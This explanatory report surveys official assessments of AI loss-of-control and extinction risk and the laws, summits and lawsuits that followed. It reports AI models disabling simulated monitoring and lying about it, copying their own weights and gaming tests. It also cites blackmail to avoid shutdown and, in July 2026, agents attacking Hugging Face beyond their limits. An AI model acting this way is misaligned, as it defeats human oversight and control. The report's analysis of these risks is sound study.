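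The contributors include people who publicly disagree with one another. Kapoor was in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although both reject much of the case for extinction risk. Kasirzadeh and Raymond Douglas, who have written about slow routes to existential catastrophe, also helped write the text. Hinton and Russell, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, were senior advisers. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commented. The group is hard to dismiss as one camp, though Bengio, who signed both 2023 appeals, had ultimate responsibility for the text.

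### What loss of control would require

In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They add that some experts think this could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The executive summary's paragraph on loss of control mentions neither outcome.

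The chapter covers "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Bengio and colleagues cover over-reliance on AI only partly, in a chapter on personal autonomy, where they call it highly speculative that small losses of autonomy could add up to wider harm. Their work is a much better guide to the argument about power-seeking AI than to the one about gradual disempowerment.

They list three conditions for an active loss of control:

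- **Capability:** the system can undermine human control, for example by making long-term plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring or copying itself.
- **Propensity:** it tends to use those abilities in harmful ways.
- **Opportunity:** people use it where it has, or can gain, the access it needs.

A harmful propensity could come from a person who tells a system to escape control, out of malice or because they have grown attached to it and think its restrictions are wrong. It could also come from training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal.

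Opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has many more chances to copy itself than a customer service chatbot, even if the same model runs both.

### What it found about present systems

Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the abilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Researchers told one model that certain files were its own weights, and it copied them to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and agents lost track of long tasks. To cause a loss of control, a system would have to combine several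 such abilities over a long period in the real world.

Some of these limits did not last. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together for days, so the reassuring finding about "current" systems applies only to the models of late 2025. The agents' attack on Hugging Face still fell short of the definition in the February report, because the company shut them out within about two days.

The second edition drew on more evidence than the first, which came out in January 2025. In the year between them, models became better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so developers were more likely to miss a dangerous ability before release. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". However, most of the new evidence came from laboratories, and Bengio and colleagues concluded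 that it was still not enough to determine whether the behaviour would develop into loss of control as models improved.

Official scientific assessments report the disagreement among experts without settling it. Some experts consider extinction plausible, while others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. They do not say how many experts hold each view.

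The International AI Safety Report makes more use of forecasts about AI progress than of estimates of the probability of extinction. Its 2026 edition includes predictions developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. Unlike a probability of extinction, these forecasts can be checked within a few years.

### Britain's "remote chance"

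In October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the UK Government Office for Science said there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, although many experts thought it very unlikely. In another paper, which covered only the period to 2025, the government judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by then.

Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) distinguished catastrophic from existential risk. The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and focused on the following three years. It defined catastrophe using the threshold in the government's National Risk Register, which is more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The 2022 forecasting tournament defined catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity,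 about 800,000 times as many deaths.

The committee thought AI might cause a catastrophe by helping someone release a biological or chemical agent, by enabling much more destructive cyberattacks, or by failing suddenly while running water or electricity supplies. It judged such catastrophes "not likely within three years" but said nobody could rule them out. On existential risk, it made three separate judgements:

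- it was "almost certain" that none would materialise within three years;
- it was "highly likely" that none would within a decade;
- there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" that one would at some point.

British intelligence analysts assign probabilities to these phrases. A "remote chance" is at most about 5%, "highly likely" is about 80–90%, and "almost certain" is about 95% or more. If the committee used them that way, its second judgement would leave a 10–20% chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years, which contradicts the "remote chance" in its third. The members probably meant something less exact, but a reader who knows the scale could infer a much higher risk than they intended.

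Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, told the committee that he did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Russell testified that the models could not make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would seem to need to do to overcome human resistance. But he could not be certain that researchers would take more than 20 years to give them this ability. AI agents now complete many tasks that take people several hours. That is still far from planning a takeover, but it makes the committee's ten-year judgement less secure.

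The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said the government had focused too narrowly on high-stakes safety. It still wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs for an AI catastrophe, although scientists understood the warning signs for pandemics well. The committee asked the government's AI Safety Institute to develop warning signs for AI.

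These were the views of one committee. In a November debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked the House only to take note of them.

British bodies have since published more test results than conclusions about the risk. In 2025 the Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested two models on the steps an AI system would need to copy itself. Bengio and colleagues report that both did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps. The Institute also provides part of the secretariat for their report. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about security, opportunity and growth but did not mention loss of control.

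### AI beside asteroids and nuclear war

In a 2022 law, the US Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide, and asked for expert estimates of their likelihood over 30 years. RAND published the resulting assessment in October 2024, before its separate study of how AI might cause extinction. The assessment compared AI with nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

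RAND's researchers expected the risks that depend on human activity, including AI, to grow over the coming decade. Asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions are no more likely than before, and scientists can estimate their frequency from telescope surveys, craters and old volcanic deposits. The researchers gave no comparable frequency for AI.

Much of their concern was that AI could make other disasters worse, including pandemics and nuclear war, or destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. This makes it hard to rank AI against the other threats, because an AI-assisted epidemic would count as both an AI risk and a pandemic risk. It also means AI could add to the danger without escaping human control.

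### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. UN officials do not review or approve its findings. The panel covers only non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear forces.

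The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in its *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven areas, including science, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel mainly warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Moon (2026) reports in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* that the panel also thought AI was "neither inherently good nor bad".

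Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction of catastrophe. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, changed the meaning by presenting science as what could be harmed.

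In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* called the Hugging Face attack one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control. The panel based this judgment on the two companies' accounts, METR's investigation and wider research. It gave no probability or date for a severe case.

The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), used stronger language, saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". In it, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the three conditions he and his colleagues listed in February.

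The definition had changed, however. The panel's definition covers situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That could include a failure lasting a few days, so OpenAI's agents arguably met the definition. The February definition requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, which was not true of the July attack. Someone who read both documents could overestimate how much the danger had grown, because part of the difference is in the wording.

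Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated poor corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would put more weight on holding companies liable, and they call the panel opaque. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly argues that talk of "rogue" agents attributes human qualities to software and obscures important issues. The panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned about how developers train agents. The evidence supports both explanations, because OpenAI restarted its tests without fully containing the agents, and many agents knowingly broke the limits they had.

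On 23 September, two days after the panel's brief, Bengio went further in his own name. He told members of the UN Security Council that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had offered no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The panel did not adopt these views as findings. Because Bengio has a role in both the panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

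### The assessments side by side

| Assessment | Risk it names | Probability | Time frame | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, on catastrophe | Over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage | No figure; "not likely" | Three years | Cannot be ruled out |
| The same committee, on existential risk | A global threat to human life | No figure; "remote chance" | "Almost certain" not within three years; "highly likely" not within ten | Long-term likelihood and timing disputed |
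| RAND, for Homeland Security | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide | No comparable figure for AI | Coming decade | Highly uncertain for AI |
| Bengio and colleagues | Loss of control that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse | None | None | Likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous" |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop AI | None | None | Does not predict a severe case or treat uncertainty as reassuring |

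### Why do most of them avoid a number?

The risk is hard to estimate, mainly because there are no past cases to count and no accepted way to calculate it. Bengio and colleagues say researchers still lack detailed models of how loss of control would happen. Russell told the Lords committee that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of large language models could not do the same.

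If each of the three conditions for loss of control were given its own probability, moderate disagreements about each one would multiply into a very large disagreement about the total, as with Carlsmith's premises. Tests cannot yet narrow the range of estimates much, because models may recognise a test and researchers may write unusually tempting scenarios.

The assessors' mandates probably also discourage them from putting a number on the risk of extinction. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend specific policies, and the General Assembly asked its panel for policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" findings. Readers would take an official 5% chance of human extinction as a demand for drastic action, and might take 0.1% as permission to carry on.

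Leaving out a probability estimate makes AI harder to compare with other dangers. The Lancet Commission, for example, had to rely on forecasts from 2022. A finance ministry that has to divide money between pandemics and AI also needs an estimate, and it may use one that nobody has examined carefully. Official assessors could reduce this problem by publishing the range of existing estimates, along with who made each one and what outcome it covers, without endorsing any.

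## How have governments and the United Nations acted on the warnings?

Governments have mostly responded to warnings of extinction with rules about disasters whose harm can be measured. California requires the largest AI developers to plan for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and two weeks later he signed voluntary safety commitments with leading companies.

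### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments that met at Bletchley Park that November did not repeat the word "extinction" from the Center for AI Safety's statement. They thought the harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, so countries with different worries could all sign. The declaration created no legal duties, but governments resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous abilities.

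Three more summits followed, and the wording changed each time:

| Summit | Who agreed | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | "Severe risks", including models that evade human oversight |
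| Paris, February 2025 | Dozens of countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | An "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, Britain and China | "Potential security aspects" |

The ministers in Seoul dropped "catastrophic" but described loss of control more precisely. In their statement, published with the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they wrote that a model might get round safeguards, manipulate and deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without permission. They also planned to define when a model's risks would be severe without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. National leaders signed a separate declaration in Seoul that referred only to a "broad range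 of risks".

In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign an international AI declaration. US Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The British government instead thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some "harder questions" about national security, DW reported.

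The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". The summit was mainly about spreading AI's benefits, which may explain why so many more countries endorsed the result. The declaration expressed less concern than earlier ones, even though the second *International AI Safety Report*, published the same month, contained more evidence of dangerous abilities than the first.

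### What has China agreed to?

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts. It attended the Seoul meeting but did not endorse the ministers' statement there, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China has therefore formally agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through problems of control, but has not joined the other governments' more detailed account of how that might happen.

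The *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (October 2023) called for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries that hold back AI development elsewhere, and called for a larger role for the United Nations. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* from China's national standards committee for cybersecurity (September 2024) went further, warning that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans.

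That is blunter than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. But the framework is guidance, and neither document commits China to slowing its developers down.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

In 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, and then asked a group of experts for advice. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the next bill, SB 53, as a weaker sequel that put into law the group's recommendations for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

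Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
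- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

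New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition, but the original bill was tougher. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

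The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such ban. It covers more disasters, because the number of victims needed for a catastrophe fell from 100 to 51, but it requires companies to do less about them. Maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators also copied a sentence in California's law that expresses "concern" over catastrophic risks, but left out its examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

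The European Union starts from kinds of danger instead of a number of victims. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to help companies meet that duty, and the EU's AI Office published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers following the Code must always assess:

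- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

### What developers have to do

The Code, which helps companies meet their duties under the AI Act, is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). A developer that doesn't sign it must still meet those duties in some other way. The table compares the Code with the two state laws.

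| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty for large developers | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | The same, in more detail | Assess systemic risks and reduce them to an acceptable level |
| When releasing a model | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments | The same | Send a safety report to the AI Office beforehand |
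| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU reporting rules. Both states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

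Neither state sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each company writes its own plan and chooses its own thresholds, and it breaks the law if it departs from the plan or misleads the public about it. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) leaves less to the company. Its signatories accept that they will often need to use at least the best available methods, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones.

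California also covers risks before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They may not stop safety staff from reporting a serious danger, and they must give them an anonymous way to report one within the company. New York creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

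The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much reporting duties depend on definitions. California's rule on reporting a "loss of control" did not apply because nobody died or was injured. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to produce, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had designed the test to produce hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the company had to report the attack.

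### Why count deaths instead of naming extinction?

A court can establish how many people an incident killed, but it can't reliably test a claim that a new model raised the chance of extinction from 1% to 2%. Companies also have to know what a law requires before they can obey it, a related need reflected in Hochul's objection to the first RAISE bill. Counting victims also lets legislators who disagree about extinction vote for the same bill. California's lawmakers wrote only that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks and adopted no estimate of their likelihood.

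A penalty for causing extinction would also come too late. Rules that apply to smaller disasters, or to deception that hurts nobody, let officials learn from what Carlsmith calls warning shots. This works only if smaller failures come first and resemble the larger ones, which MIRI doubts.

One drawback is that the laws put very different disasters in the same category. An incident that killed 60 people and one that killed all 8 billion would both exceed California's threshold, and the largest fine for a missing risk assessment is the same whichever danger the company overlooked. The words "single incident" also exclude gradual disempowerment, which might never produce an event that a company could report.

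### From Türk's speech to the December deadlines

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in his opening statement to the Human Rights Council (*HRC63*, 2026) that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". "Existential risk" was a stronger term than the summit declarations had used. Most of the half-hour speech was about wars, repression and inequality.

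Türk said that AI that escapes its test environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". The first example resembles the July attack and the second resembles Anthropic's experiments, though he did not mention that the people blackmailed in those experiments were fictional. *UN: Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat* (Raja, 2026) reports that he called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety, red lines agreed between countries, and independent verification, and promised to write to AI companies. The state laws require disclosure, which is much less than a guarantee of safety, and Türk has no power to make companies provide one.

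Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same month. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Coxon warned of human extinction and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Giving up a job at a leading company suggests that the warning was sincere and makes it hard to dismiss as marketing. The resignation adds little evidence about how extinction would happen, which Coxon admitted was hard to explain.

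On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just machines far more capable than people. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition of AI.

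In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary, as they are in the accord.

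Between those statements, two groups sued AI companies. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity. Two months earlier, subscribers had sued several of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

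California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, November 2026). A court can decide this more easily than it can decide whether to grant what Public Citizen wants, because it can examine what OpenAI knew in July and what precautions it took. To side with Public Citizen, a judge would have to act largely on forecasts about systems that do not yet exist.

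The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have a common standard to check against.

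In Congress, members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes how they differ:

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
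| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast AI's abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem that the July attack exposed, because evaluators inside a company could examine models before release. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. That matters to California and New York because the Trump administration has promoted a single federal law to replace differing state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

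As of early December 2026, the measures had the following legal force:

| Measure | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| Summit declarations and Türk's demands | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes; following the Code is one way to comply |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | No |
| Three proposals in Congress | No; none has become law |
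| Lawsuits by Public Citizen and California | Only if a court issues an order |

### Do promises work without enforcement?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise, such as the White House accord, may lose some trust but pays no fine. Critics say that even binding laws share part of this weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. SB 53's fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

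Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that some have become law. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, though some did so inconsistently. SB 53 made publication compulsory and barred large developers from ignoring their own plans. A company can still weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would see the change, but the law gives them no power to reverse it.

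Lawsuits are another form of enforcement, since a court can compare a company's conduct with its published plan. But they could also discourage executives from warning about extinction if those warnings become evidence against their companies, as in Public Citizen's suit.

### Would regulation hand the lead to rivals?

Vance and Trump fear that strict rules would hold back American companies, and Trump is particularly concerned about China. If a less careful country took the lead, it could build the same dangerous systems, and the rest of the world could have less influence over how people use them.

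The fear of losing the lead in AI is a reasonable argument against some parts of the SAFE AI Act but a poor one against SB 53. Writing a safety plan and reporting an incident within 72 hours take little time compared with training a frontier model, and smaller companies are exempt from the heavier duties in California and New York. A limit on how fast AI's abilities may grow would be a much greater disadvantage if other countries did not adopt it.

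An international agreement would reduce the problem, and China's documents give negotiators some common ground because they describe loss of control as a danger. Each side would still need to know that the other was complying. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which the United States and China both endorsed, provide for no inspections. Türk's call for independent verification addresses this gap, but he did not say in the speech who would do the verifying or how inspectors would get into another country's laboratories.

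Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, falls between these cases. It could delay sales by months, but a company could keep training its next model while it waited, so the country's technical lead might shrink very little. Because training could continue, approval would also do little about models that cause harm inside a laboratory or escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.
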